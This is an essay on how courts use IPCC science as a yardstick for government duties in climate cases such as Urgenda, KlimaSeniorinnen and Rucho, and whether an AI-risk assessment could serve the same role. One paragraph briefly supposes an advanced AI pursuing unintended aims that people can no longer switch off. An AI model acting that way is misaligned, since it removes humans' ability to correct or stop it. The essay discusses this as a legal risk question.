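# Scientific consensus as a measure of government duty: from climate rulings to AI catastrophic risk

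## What a court needs before it can judge a government's pledge

In climate litigation against governments, citizens or associations ask a court to rule that a state is breaking a legal duty towards them by doing too little about climate change. *Let the Courts Decide?* (Bookman, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) counts 3,096 climate cases of all kinds worldwide up to June 2025, nearly two thirds of them in the United States. Far fewer cases challenge a whole country's targets or policies. *Separation of Powers* (Eckes, Nedevska and Setzer, 2025) reports just over seventy by May 2022. One of them, Urgenda v. State of the Netherlands, ended in December 2019, when the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020.

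In a simplified climate case, a woman in her late seventies tells a judge that heatwaves endanger her life. Her government has promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent within ten years, and she thinks that is too little. The government answers that it has a plan and is carrying it out. The judge cannot determine from the plan alone whether 20 per cent is enough. The court needs a yardstick, an external measure against which it can compare what a government has promised or done. In climate cases, judges have often taken theirs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments have also begun to make promises about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If a citizen argued that one of those promises was too weak to protect her life, the judge would again need a yardstick, but it is much less clear where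 the judge would find one.

### The duty to protect

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 states of the Council of Europe, and people who have lost in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Many Convention rights forbid the state to interfere with people. A positive obligation instead requires the state to take steps to protect them, including from private actors such as a factory owner or a violent neighbour. Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law". The *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the Court's registry, derives three duties from the article: a general duty to protect life by law, a duty not to kill intentionally, and a duty to investigate when the state may have failed in either. The Court has also long applied Article 8, the right to respect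 for private and family life, to pollution that harms people's homes and health.

In cases about policing, the Court developed one test of how much a state must do. Authorities breach Article 2 if they knew or should have known that a particular person's life was in real and immediate danger and did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of them. The test contains no number, and it can apply even if nobody has died. The Court has examined, for example, a complaint from people whom Hungary had excluded from a witness protection programme. But the danger has to be close. In Brincat v. Malta, which concerned former shipyard workers exposed to asbestos for years, the Court held that Article 2 did not cover those whose present illnesses neither threatened their lives nor led inevitably to cancer. It found a breach of Article 8 instead. For complaints about climate change, Article 2 applies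 only where there is a "real and imminent" risk to life.

Seminara (2016) counts this case law as part of European risk regulation, alongside the better-known rules of the EU's internal market. Unlike many of those rules, which set numerical limits such as milligrams of a substance per kilogram of product, Articles 2 and 8 contain no such limits.

The European Court of Human Rights also leaves states considerable freedom in how they protect people, on the ground that national authorities know local conditions better and answer to voters. Lawyers call this freedom the margin of appreciation. A state that faces floods may build dykes, move houses or install sirens, and the Court will rarely choose among them.

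The Court had to decide how far that freedom goes in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), its first ruling against a state over climate change. Four women and an association of older women had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The Court ruled the four women's complaints inadmissible because the women did not meet the especially high threshold it set for individual victims. On the association's complaint, it found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, according to its press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

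The European Court of Human Rights gave Switzerland a wide margin of appreciation, or discretion, over how to meet its climate goals, but a narrower one over the goals themselves. It left Switzerland to work out specific measures with the help of the Committee of Ministers, the intergovernmental body that supervises how states carry out judgments. The Amsterdam law professor Christina Eckes, in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, reads the ruling as reducing the margin for mitigation objectives (targets to cut emissions) and obliging each state to quantify its fair share of the global effort.

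A court that reviews the goal a government has set needs some idea of what goal would be sufficient. If the court defers to the government on both the goal and how to reach it, it hardly needs such a standard, since it can ask whether the government looked at the problem and responded sensibly.

### What happens when the measure is missing

To judge a government's pledge, a court needs what United States constitutional law calls a judicially manageable standard, a rule precise enough to apply without making the policy choice itself. The phrase goes back to a 1962 Supreme Court case about voting districts, which the Federal Judicial Center recounts in *Baker v. Carr* (2020). Tennessee's constitution required new districts every ten years, but the legislature had passed no new plan since 1901, and as people moved, some districts became far more populous than others. Voters sued. A lower court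 agreed that the state had violated their rights but dismissed the case because an earlier Supreme Court opinion had warned judges to stay out of the "political thicket".

The Supreme Court reversed that dismissal by six votes to two. Justice William Brennan listed the features of a "political question", which federal courts must leave to the elected branches. One was "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards for resolving it". He found no such lack in the Tennessee case because courts could apply the ordinary law of equal protection.

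Brennan gave no figure for how unequal districts could be, but the lower court in Tennessee still found a breach. After the state passed a new map in June 1962, the court upheld the plan for one chamber and condemned the plan for the other as "utterly arbitrary and lacking in rationality", leaving the legislature to repair it. The Supreme Court did not announce the principle of "one person, one vote" until 1963, and did not require congressional districts to be as equal in population as practicable until 1964.

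The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite outcome in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), on partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party. North Carolina's Republicans had told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones; a leader of the effort explained that he did not think an 11–2 map was possible. In Maryland, Democrats needed to move about 10,000 people out of a district to equalise its population, but they moved roughly 360,000 out and 350,000 in. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, called the maps highly partisan "by any measure" and accepted that such results "reasonably seem unjust", but the majority threw out both cases.

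Roberts started from the premise that the Constitution allows some partisanship in districting. A court must therefore decide "How much is too much?", and he found no standard in the Constitution for answering that. He contrasted this with the requirement that districts have equal populations, which is "relatively easy to administer as a matter of math".

Several of Roberts's arguments carry over to pledges. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, had proposed ranking the possible maps that satisfy the state's own districting criteria and measuring how far the actual map lies from the median. Roberts asked whether 20 per cent away from the median would be acceptable, or 40, or 60. He also objected that a constitutional limit should not depend on criteria "offered by the gerrymanderers themselves". A court that measures a government only against its own promise faces the same objection, because the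 government that promised least can comply most easily. Roberts distrusted forecasts too. In the Court's two leading gerrymandering cases, the challengers had predicted that the maps would lock in the other party's advantage. But Indiana's Democrats gained seats within months of losing their case and later took the chamber, and Pennsylvania's held a majority of the state's delegation two years after losing theirs.

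Other parts of the opinion help the citizen. Legislatures and state constitutions can supply the missing standard. Florida's constitution, for example, banned maps drawn to favour a party, and a Florida court then struck one down. Roberts also conceded that common experience gives content to terms such as "substantial risk" and "substantial harm", which are similar to the words that decide cases under Article 2. Kagan replied to his main argument, with some force, that a judge who cannot say exactly where the line falls may still recognise a case far beyond it.

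A cautious lawyer might fairly warn against giving the American political question doctrine too much weight in Europe. The doctrine protects the other branches of the US federal government from federal judges. The Convention contains no such bar, and Strasbourg mostly handles the same worry by widening the margin of appreciation. *Rucho* still shows the difficulty clearly, because everyone agreed about what the mapmakers had done and hardly anyone defended it, yet that agreement did not give the court a measure for judging it.

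### Danger, level and compliance

The word "yardstick" covers three different jobs, as the regulation of lead in drinking water shows. Toxicologists establish the danger by showing that lead harms children's brains. A law sets the level of protection people are owed by capping the lead in tap water. An inspector can then test the water to check whether the water company complies. The level of protection is the hardest of the three to get from science alone. Toxicologists know of no safe dose of lead, so regulators choose the cap based partly on what pipes and treatment plants can achieve.

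In *Rucho* the harm was plain, but the court lacked a level for judging it. If a government's own pledge contains a figure and a date, a court can use it to check compliance, but the pledge cannot show that the figure was high enough. Evidence in climate cases also addresses adequacy and compliance separately. *Science in the courtroom* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 strategic climate lawsuits and finds that in cases against governments, the parties use science to demonstrate the impacts of warming, to test national targets against global temperature goals, and to assess whether the state is meeting its targets.

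Much of that science comes from the IPCC, which assesses published research rather than conducting its own. It issues a full Assessment Report every seven to nine years, after a long review by scientists and governments. Courts rarely question its findings on the dangers of climate change.

The pledges come from the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last, but the country chooses the figure. Bookman and colleagues cite an IPCC estimate that global emissions would have to fall 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030 to keep the 1.5°C limit within reach, and a projection that current pledges lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. The pledges together therefore fall short. This doesn't settle whether Switzerland's pledge falls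 short, because 43 per cent is a global figure and somebody has to decide how countries should divide the cuts.

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, through misuse or malfunction. For example, a group could misuse a model to help build a biological weapon, or a malfunctioning system could pursue aims its developers never intended and that people can no longer switch off. A court can easily check whether a government has kept a climate pledge, because emissions are measured in tonnes. A promise to keep AI safe has no such obvious unit, so a court could have trouble judging even whether the government has complied.

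### Two readings of "precondition"

The view that rulings like Urgenda require scientific consensus can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, no claim can succeed without agreed science. On the narrower reading, a claim may succeed without it, but no court can then order a specific level of protection. The court could still declare that the government has failed in its duty and tell it to do better.

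Eckes and colleagues find that worries about judges overstepping their role arise at four stages of a climate case: when the court asks whether it may hear the claim, whether a right or duty exists, whether the state has breached it, and what exactly the state must now do. These stages help distinguish the two readings. On the strong reading, a claimant without agreed science loses before the court reaches the question of what to order. On the narrow reading, she gets that far, and the lack of an agreed figure limits only the remedy. Eckes and colleagues report that some courts have answered the breach of a substantive duty with a procedural order, such as one to draw up a proper plan, which needs no percentage. On either reading, agreed science is not enough to win. A US appeals court dismissed Juliana v. United States, a climate suit brought by young people, even though it called their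 case impressive.

If the strong reading is right, a citizen can't win a case against her government over AI risk until experts agree about the danger. If the narrow reading is right, a court could find the government in breach while experts still disagree, and order it to assess the risk and publish a plan, but not to bring the risk below a stated figure. Past cases can decide between the two readings. A single clear win for citizens over a danger whose probability experts disputed would disprove the strong reading. Only a court order for a specific level of protection, made without an agreed figure to base it on, would disprove the narrow one.

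## Why courts treat IPCC reports as settled science

People who sue governments over climate change rarely have to prove that the danger exists, because the government has usually already accepted that by taking part in the process that produces the IPCC's reports.

### From nomination to approval

Governments and observer organisations first nominate experts, and the scientists who lead the IPCC's three working groups pick authors from the nominations. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of warming and how to adapt to it, and Working Group III how to cut emissions. The authors read the published research on their subject and write chapters on which conclusions it supports and how strongly. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

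At the last stage, governments accept the full chapters, which run to thousands of pages, as a whole. They go through the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a plenary meeting that works by consensus, with authors present. Delegates can ask the authors to reword or drop a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that doesn't match the chapters.

Judges quote from both the summaries and the chapters beneath them. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on what states must do about climate change, takes many of its findings from a Summary for Policymakers. But the finding that 1.5°C of warming "is not considered 'safe' for most nations" comes from a chapter of a 2018 special report. Governments accepted that chapter without the line-by-line review they give summaries, and a defendant could use this difference to challenge the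 finding.

### What "likely" means

The IPCC's guidance for its authors ties certain words to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, repeated these terms in its advisory opinion. Human influence is "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971 (a probability of at least 90%). It has "likely" made extreme events such as heatwaves more probable (at least two in three). Warming is "more likely than not" to reach 1.5°C before 2040, even if emissions are very low. English and American civil courts generally ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, so they can treat a finding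 rated "likely" as proved even if a scientist considers it unsettled. Many courts in continental Europe require a higher standard of proof.

The IPCC rates confidence on a separate five-step scale, from very low to very high, with no percentages. Authors choose a step based on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. "Medium confidence" may describe a few studies that agree or many studies with conflicting results, so it doesn't mean a 50 per cent chance. Some findings carry no label because the authors regard them as fact, including the finding that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming".

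IPCC reports state how confident the experts are in their findings, so a judge doesn't have to estimate this herself. The ICJ held states to a "stringent" standard of care in carrying out their climate plans. It justified this by quoting an IPCC finding that the risks grow with every increment of warming, and it included the IPCC's label, "very high confidence".

### A finding the defendant has already accepted

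When a government has approved an IPCC report, claimants suing it have something close to an admission. Andrew Gage, an attorney at West Coast Environmental Law in Vancouver, told Scientific American that the fossil fuel industry rarely challenges IPCC findings in court because its own scientists have had a say in the review. This applies more strongly to governments, which approve the reports as well as comment on them. April Williamson of the Climate Litigation Network, which supports cases against governments, told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that courts give the IPCC "considerable weight" and that its reports reflect a political consensus as well as a scientific one.

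Both are lawyers on the claimants' side, but the ICJ proceedings support their claim. The participants, who included the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China, disagreed about states' obligations. But according to the advisory opinion, they agreed that IPCC reports are the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change.

Governments often endorse a finding a second time, at the yearly conferences under the climate treaties. In Cancún in 2010, they recognised that deep cuts in emissions were required according to science, citing the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report. In 2023, the parties to the Paris Agreement recognised the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. A claimant who relies on the 43 per cent figure can therefore cite the states as well as the scientists.

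A government that accepts a finding in this way can still deny that it has any consequences for its own policy. Walker-Crawford and colleagues find that parties mostly argue about how to interpret the IPCC in light of the legal question, and seldom about whether to trust it. But a new report can have legal effects by itself. In *Regime Interaction and Interpretation*, Wewerinke-Singh and Mead (2025) describe Thomson, a New Zealand case about a minister who had not reviewed the country's 2050 target after the IPCC published its Fifth Assessment Report. The High Court dismissed the application but found that the new report had obliged the minister to review the target.

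### How courts rank evidence

Most judges have no training in climate science, and the parties may hand them anything from an IPCC volume to a campaign group's briefing. In the 17 lawsuits they studied, Walker-Crawford and colleagues found that courts tend to judge a document by who wrote it and how thoroughly others reviewed it. The result is a rough ranking, which the guide presents in a diagram borrowed from a 2025 conference paper by A. Williamson:

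1. IPCC reports
2. Reports by regional and national scientific advisory bodies
3. Peer-reviewed articles
4. Expert reports written for the case
5. Other publicly available reports

Courts tend to accept material near the top of the hierarchy of evidence as established fact, while the parties are more likely to dispute material near the bottom. A document can gain weight by relying on material from a higher level, as when an expert report mainly explains what the IPCC found and applies it to the facts of the case.

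No court has adopted this ranking as a rule, and 17 cases are a small sample. The researchers chose the cases partly for their prominence and partly because the documents were public, and some of the team have advised or worked with litigants. The top of the ranking is the most secure, since the use of IPCC assessment reports was the clearest similarity across all the cases. The order lower down probably varies more by country. In many civil law countries, for example, the court appoints an expert and gives that expert's conclusions great weight, whereas in common law countries each side usually brings its own expert.

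Courts also differ in why they trust the IPCC. Zhu and Fan (2024), as summarised by Walker-Crawford and colleagues, found that European judges, particularly in the Netherlands, France and Germany, stress that the IPCC is intergovernmental and that its reports rest on consensus. They found that United States courts put more weight on neutrality, rigorous peer review and the authors' expertise. American evidence law may explain part of this difference, because federal judges have to screen expert testimony for reliability, and in 1993 the Supreme Court told them to consider peer review as one factor.

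If Zhu and Fan are right, government involvement in the IPCC's assessments reassures a judge in The Hague but might worry one in Washington. The IPCC satisfies both because experts review the chapters and governments approve the summary. An assessment with only one of these safeguards would probably be accepted in fewer legal systems.

### The International Court of Justice and the IPCC

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ in March 2023 what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what follows if they fail. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion doesn't bind states, but it carries authority in other courts. Climate litigators Avila, Campos and colleagues reported in their February 2026 notes on the opinion that lawyers were already widely using it.

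At the Court's invitation, a group of past and present IPCC authors briefed the judges on climate science on 26 November 2024, six days before the first oral statements. *ICJ*, an explainer from the climate news site Carbon Brief, calls the private meeting an unusual move and lists the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other scientists among those present. In an ordinary trial, a judge who heard experts without the parties present would probably face an appeal. But advisory proceedings have no defendant, and everyone in this one accepted the experts' authority.

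The advisory opinion relies primarily on the IPCC for its account of the science. It calls the reports "comprehensive and authoritative restatements of the best available science", but adds the qualifier "at the time of their publication". Anyone deciding what counts as significant harm to the climate must consider that science.

The science also helps determine how careful a state must be. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, each state must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. The ICJ held that this standard becomes more demanding where generally recognised evidence shows that serious harm is highly probable. States must also seek the information they need, as far as their means allow. D'Apote's *In Science We Trust* describes a wider tendency for courts to use science to construct and interpret climate duties,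 no longer merely as supporting evidence.

The ICJ did not, however, make the duty depend on scientific consensus. It agreed with an earlier ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and added that states should not delay prevention because of scientific uncertainty. This fits the narrow reading of "precondition" better than the strong one, since weaker evidence lowers the standard of care without removing the duty. But these passages concern a duty to prevent environmental harm, and a human rights court need not follow them.

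#### The legal weight of 1.5°C

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, which on its face makes the lower figure an aspiration. In its advisory opinion, the ICJ nevertheless treated 1.5°C as the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". It cited conference decisions from Glasgow in 2021 and from the 2023 review of progress, in which the parties resolved to pursue 1.5°C and called for national targets aligned with it. Under the law of treaties, such later agreements count as evidence of what a treaty means.

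The legal force of 1.5°C comes mainly from what states agreed. The IPCC had reported that risks would be greater at 2°C than at 1.5°C, but also that 1.5°C was unsafe for most nations. Science alone would not have produced that number. The ICJ fairly described it as a "scientifically based consensus target". Claimants had been using the figure well before the ICJ's opinion. Walker-Crawford and colleagues cite a count in which a target of 1.5°C or lower featured prominently in 26 of 54 cases filed against governments after 2018.

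#### Can a court review a national pledge?

In its advisory opinion, the ICJ rejected some participants' argument that the content of a nationally determined contribution is a matter of discretion because each country defines its own. The Paris Agreement provides that each new contribution "will" reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", and the ICJ read "will" as a requirement. It held that a country must do its utmost rather than file a plan as a formality, and that the plan must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal.

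That opens pledges to review, but it doesn't supply the figure a judge would need. The ICJ said the standard varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, and gave no formula for combining them. Its clearest numerical test applies to all the plans "taken together", which must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The combined pledges fail that test, but any one government can blame the others for the shortfall. Avila and colleagues highlight a passage that partly answers this excuse. It requires states to co-operate towards concrete reduction targets or a method for working out individual contributions, and bars them from presenting their efforts as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

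A country must make its best efforts to meet the target it has set, but missing that target does not in itself breach the Agreement.

### Objections to relying on the IPCC

The IPCC publishes slowly, having completed its sixth round of reports in March 2023, with the next full set not due until around the end of the decade. Claimants who bring newer research have to rely on evidence that courts rank lower. *Filling the evidentiary gap in climate litigation* (Stuart-Smith, Otto and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 lawsuits and found that their evidence lagged considerably behind the science. It mainly criticised the evidence on causation, the link between a particular defendant's emissions and a particular loss, where litigants were neglecting existing methods. The delay between reports does less harm in a case about a national target, because the basic findings are old and stable. It also protects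 courts from relying on a single striking study that later proves wrong. A government can't rely on an old report indefinitely, because under the advisory opinion new scientific knowledge can raise the standard of due diligence.

A more serious objection is that the IPCC's figures for emission cuts come from mitigation pathways and do not prescribe what anyone should do. These pathways are computer-modelled routes that global emissions might take over the century under various assumptions about technology, cost and growth. As Walker-Crawford and colleagues explain, the 43 per cent figure comes from pathways with a more than 50 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C with at most a limited overshoot, in which temperatures pass the limit by about 0.1°C and then come back down. A two-in-three chance, or no overshoot at all, would require a different figure. A court that adopts the 43 per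 cent figure therefore also adopts those choices about probability and overshoot. Scenarios also face challenges that findings about the physical climate mostly avoid. When Dutch campaigners sued Shell, the company disputed both the credibility and the relevance of the scenarios used against it.

The IPCC reports what would have to happen for the world to stay within 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement supplies the decision to aim for that limit. Together they give a requirement for the world as a whole. *The use of elements of the Paris Agreement and IPCC reports* (Doelle, Seck and Klug, 2024) finds that courts use both mainly to interpret other law, which is more modest than enforcing a scenario. A judge starts from a right to life or a duty of care, then consults the report and the treaty to determine what it requires. It is harder to derive a requirement for a single country, because neither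 the pathway nor the temperature goal divides the effort among countries, a gap the Urgenda litigation had to address.

Government approval is also partly political. At the Berlin meeting in 2014, governments removed several graphs from the summary on mitigation. The graphs, which grouped countries' emissions by income, stayed in the underlying report. The defendants in climate cases have thus helped to edit the text courts use to judge them. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar complaint in *Rucho* about criteria offered by the gerrymanderers themselves.

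But a government that wants softer language in a summary has to persuade its rivals, including low-lying islands with strong reasons to resist, and the authors must also accept the change. The need for consensus probably makes the summaries cautious, which disadvantages claimants but also makes it hard for a government to call them alarmist. Material that delegates cut from a summary often remains in the chapters, where judges can find it. The advisory opinion, for instance, draws on the body of a 2022 report for the estimate that developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4 per cent.

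### Features an AI assessment would have to match

The IPCC's standing in court rests on several features, the last of which comes from the treaties. An assessment of AI risk would need most of them to do the same work:

- Governments help choose the authors and approve the summary, so a defendant state can't easily disown it.
- Independent experts review the drafts, which matters most to courts wary of politics.
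- The authors assess the whole published literature, so neither side can win by picking a favourable study.
- Findings come with a stated degree of certainty, in words with fixed meanings.
- Some findings are quantities, such as tonnes, degrees and percentages by a date, that a judge can compare with a pledge.
- New editions appear regularly, and it is clear which one is current.
- States have separately agreed on a goal, so that a scientific "if" can become a legal "must".

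## From an IPCC range to an ordered percentage

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation that promotes a faster shift to a sustainable society, asked the courts to make the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent, below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The District Court in The Hague ordered a 25 per cent cut in 2015, relying on the duty of care in ordinary Dutch civil law. The Court of Appeal confirmed the order in 2018 but based it on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld that ruling on 20 December 2019.

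The two sides largely agreed about the danger. The government accepted that climate change threatened lives in the Netherlands and that Dutch emissions had to fall by 80 to 95 per cent by 2050. But it denied that the Convention obliged it to act, and it wanted to start more slowly, with a 20 per cent cut by 2020 as part of a joint EU target and faster cuts later. Once the courts had found a duty, they still had to decide whether 20 per cent was enough.

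### The steps behind the number

The courts reached 25 per cent by combining findings and decisions from several sources:

| Step | Who took it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping greenhouse gases to 450 parts per million (ppm) gives a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C | Climate scientists, through the IPCC | Science |
| The world should stay below 2°C | Governments, drawing on scientific advice | Diplomacy |
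| To meet the 450 ppm target, developed countries need to emit 25–40% less in 2020 than in 1990 | IPCC authors, using studies of how to share the effort | Science that includes fairness choices |
| Developed countries should aim for that range | Governments at UN climate conferences | Diplomacy |
| The range applies to the Netherlands individually | Dutch courts | Law |
| The Netherlands must reach at least the bottom of the range | Dutch courts | Law |

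The 450 ppm figure counts all greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The IPCC later rated the chance of staying below 2°C at that level as "likely". Choosing the 2°C limit and accepting some chance of exceeding it were policy decisions, but the Supreme Court treated the limit as a view that scientists and governments shared. By 2019 both had moved towards 1.5°C, which corresponds to about 430 ppm and requires deeper cuts, so the court could present the older target as modest.

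### Where 25 to 40 per cent came from

The range comes from Box 13.7 of the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions. Den Elzen and Höhne, who both helped write the box, explained in *Reductions of greenhouse gas emissions in Annex I and non-Annex I countries* (2008) how they had produced the range. Michel den Elzen worked at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, so the Dutch government later contested a range that a researcher at its own agency had helped produce.

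Den Elzen and Höhne had collected studies of how countries might divide the effort of cutting emissions after 2012, sixteen of which the IPCC report quoted. In a typical study, researchers first chose a level of global emissions for 2020 that fitted the concentration target. They then estimated how emissions would grow without new policies and applied a rule for dividing the allowed emissions among countries. Under one such rule, called contraction and convergence, every country moves towards the same emissions per person by a set year. Other rules require larger cuts from richer countries or from those that have contributed more to past warming. Den Elzen and Höhne left out studies with very different results and gave more weight to recent ones that covered all greenhouse gases. They did not judge which sharing rule was right.

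The paper's figures show what the range would require of developing countries. In 1990 the world emitted 31.4 billion tonnes, excluding land use and international transport. The paper's central estimate for the 450 ppm target allowed emissions to be 25 per cent higher in 2020, or 39.2 billion tonnes. If developed countries cut their 18.5 billion tonnes by a quarter, they would still emit 13.9 billion, leaving 25.3 billion for developing countries. In the older IPCC scenarios, developing countries would emit about 32 billion tonnes on average, so they would have to emit roughly a fifth less than that. If developed countries cut by 40 per cent instead, developing countries would have to emit about an eighth less.

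Global emissions in 2020 are the same whether richer countries cut by 25 or 40 per cent, but choosing 25 moves about 2.8 billion tonnes of cuts from richer countries to poorer ones. The range is wide partly because of technical disagreements, such as how fast emissions would grow, but a good part of its width comes from disagreement about which countries should make the cuts.

The same box gave ranges for two weaker targets. It described the effort of developing countries only in words, and den Elzen and Höhne added figures for them in 2008:

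| Concentration target | Developed countries in 2020, compared with 1990 | Developing countries in 2020, compared with expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25–40% lower | 15–30% lower |
| 550 ppm | 10–30% lower | 0–20% lower |
| 650 ppm | 0–25% lower | 10% lower to 10% higher |

A cut of 25 per cent fits every row of this table. It is consistent with the 2°C target only if developing countries also slow the growth of their emissions considerably. If they did nothing, even a 40 per cent cut by developed countries would lead to a concentration only slightly below 550 ppm. The Dutch courts therefore ordered a cut that was adequate only if many other governments also acted.

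An early critic, the US climate negotiator Harlan Watson, called the range premature because researchers had examined too few scenarios, according to openDemocracy's *IPCC and Harlan Watson*. He had an interest in a weaker target, but the evidence was thin. When the IPCC wrote the box, only two published studies covered all greenhouse gases at the 450 ppm level, and each had den Elzen or Höhne among its authors. About four more were in press. Den Elzen and Höhne looked at newer studies in 2008 and saw no reason to change the range. But one of those studies, by Baer and colleagues, divided the effort according to income and emissions since 1990 and arrived at a cut of about 70 per cent for developed countries.

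Lahn and Sundqvist, who traced the box's role in the climate negotiations, found that many saw it as a "fixed point", a scientific answer to how rich and poor countries should fairly share the effort. That view led to a backlash. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025) finds that value choices still strongly affect how much each country may emit in the short run, and that the resulting spread complicates legal assessments of national targets.

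The Supreme Court said little about these choices. It stated that the division between developed and other countries in the IPCC scenario followed the fairness principles of the 1992 UN climate treaty. This is generous, because the IPCC box took the studies' sharing rules as given. At least one of the studies included grandfathering, under which countries keep shares based on what they already emit. It is hard to see how that follows from a treaty under which developed countries should take the lead.

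### How governments adopted the range

The range gained legal weight because governments kept repeating it. In August 2007, a working group of countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries, recognised that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent. Den Elzen and Höhne write that the group could agree because it recognised the range without deciding to follow it, and because the United States, which had not ratified the protocol, took no part. At the full conference in Bali that December, the EU tried and failed to get every country to accept the same wording. The final text called for "deep cuts in global emissions" and cited the IPCC report in a footnote.

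Later decisions were more explicit. In Cancún in 2010 the Kyoto countries repeated the range and urged developed countries to raise their targets accordingly. In Durban in 2011 they wrote of "aiming to ensure" a reduction of "at least 25–40 per cent", and in Doha in 2012 they called on developed countries to meet it. The Supreme Court found further endorsements in Warsaw, Lima and Paris. The EU also took up the range and told the UN that developing countries should keep their emissions 15 to 30 per cent below expected growth, a figure den Elzen and Höhne had published in 2008.

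The Supreme Court concluded from this that there was "a high degree of consensus" on the need for a cut of at least 25 to 40 per cent. A sceptic could reply that the clearest texts came from a group that excluded the United States, and that the governments in that group avoided promising the cuts they said were needed. The EU committed to only 20 per cent. It offered 30 per cent if other developed countries made similar promises, but they did not.

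The Supreme Court accepted that none of the decisions was binding, which it attributed to "obvious political reasons". It relied on them as evidence of what governments believed, using a method from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, a 2008 trade union case, the Strasbourg court said that it could interpret the Convention in the light of international texts showing "common ground in modern societies", even if the state concerned had not ratified them all. Strasbourg usually applies this method to the content of a right, such as whether civil servants may form a union. The Dutch court extended it considerably by using it to find a percentage. It justified this on the ground that Article 13 of the Convention guarantees an effective remedy, so a court must at least check whether there are enough objective grounds to derive a concrete standard.

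On this reasoning, the origin of the range matters less than it first appears. Governments had read Box 13.7, argued about it and then used its figures in their own decisions, so the Netherlands could hardly disown them. If the fairness choices in the box had been only those of a few researchers, a judge would have had little reason to impose them on a government.

### From a group of countries to one

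The government's best argument was that the IPCC had given the range for developed countries as a group. A group average doesn't determine any one member's share, because some members can cut less than the average if others cut more.

The Supreme Court answered that the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own share, so in principle the range applied to each country. Countries could agree to divide the effort differently, but the Netherlands did not claim that they had done so for this range. There was also little reason for the Netherlands to do less than the average, and the government offered none. The country had one of the highest incomes per person in the group and very high emissions per person, and the EU had already given it one of the larger national targets.

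The step from the group to the Netherlands therefore depends partly on the burden of justification. The Supreme Court started from the group's average and required the government to justify going below it, without calculating a Dutch share. This works for a rich country with high emissions, but a poorer member of the group could have argued more successfully for a lower figure.

The government had also weakened its own position. Until 2011 the Dutch target for 2020 had been 30 per cent. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that the offers developed countries had made so far fell short of the 25 to 40 per cent "necessary to stay on a credible track" for 2°C. The government later lowered the target to 20 per cent without giving a scientific reason. It told the courts that it could catch up after 2020, but when asked how, it said only that there "are certainly possibilities".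 The judges could also draw on the government's later plans, which set a target of 49 per cent for 2030 by drawing a straight line to 95 per cent in 2050. The government confirmed that the same line would have required 28 per cent in 2020.

The earlier target gave the Dutch Supreme Court an official statement of how much was enough, which Chief Justice Roberts had lacked in *Rucho*. This is awkward, because a government that had never aimed for 30 per cent would have been easier to defend. But the court used the old target only as supporting evidence that the government had once shared the international view and had no good explanation for leaving it.

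### A newer report and an older range

The government also argued that the IPCC's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, had replaced the range. That report gave no figures for 2020 and described several other routes to the same temperature goal. The objection was serious because courts are supposed to use the best available science, and the range was twelve years old when the Supreme Court ruled.

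The Dutch courts examined the newer scenarios that met the goal, 87 per cent of which assumed that people would later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The Supreme Court noted that no technology could yet do this on the necessary scale. Relying on such removal would mean taking irresponsible risks, which the precautionary principle ruled out. The conferences of 2014 and 2015 also kept referring to the old range after the new report appeared.

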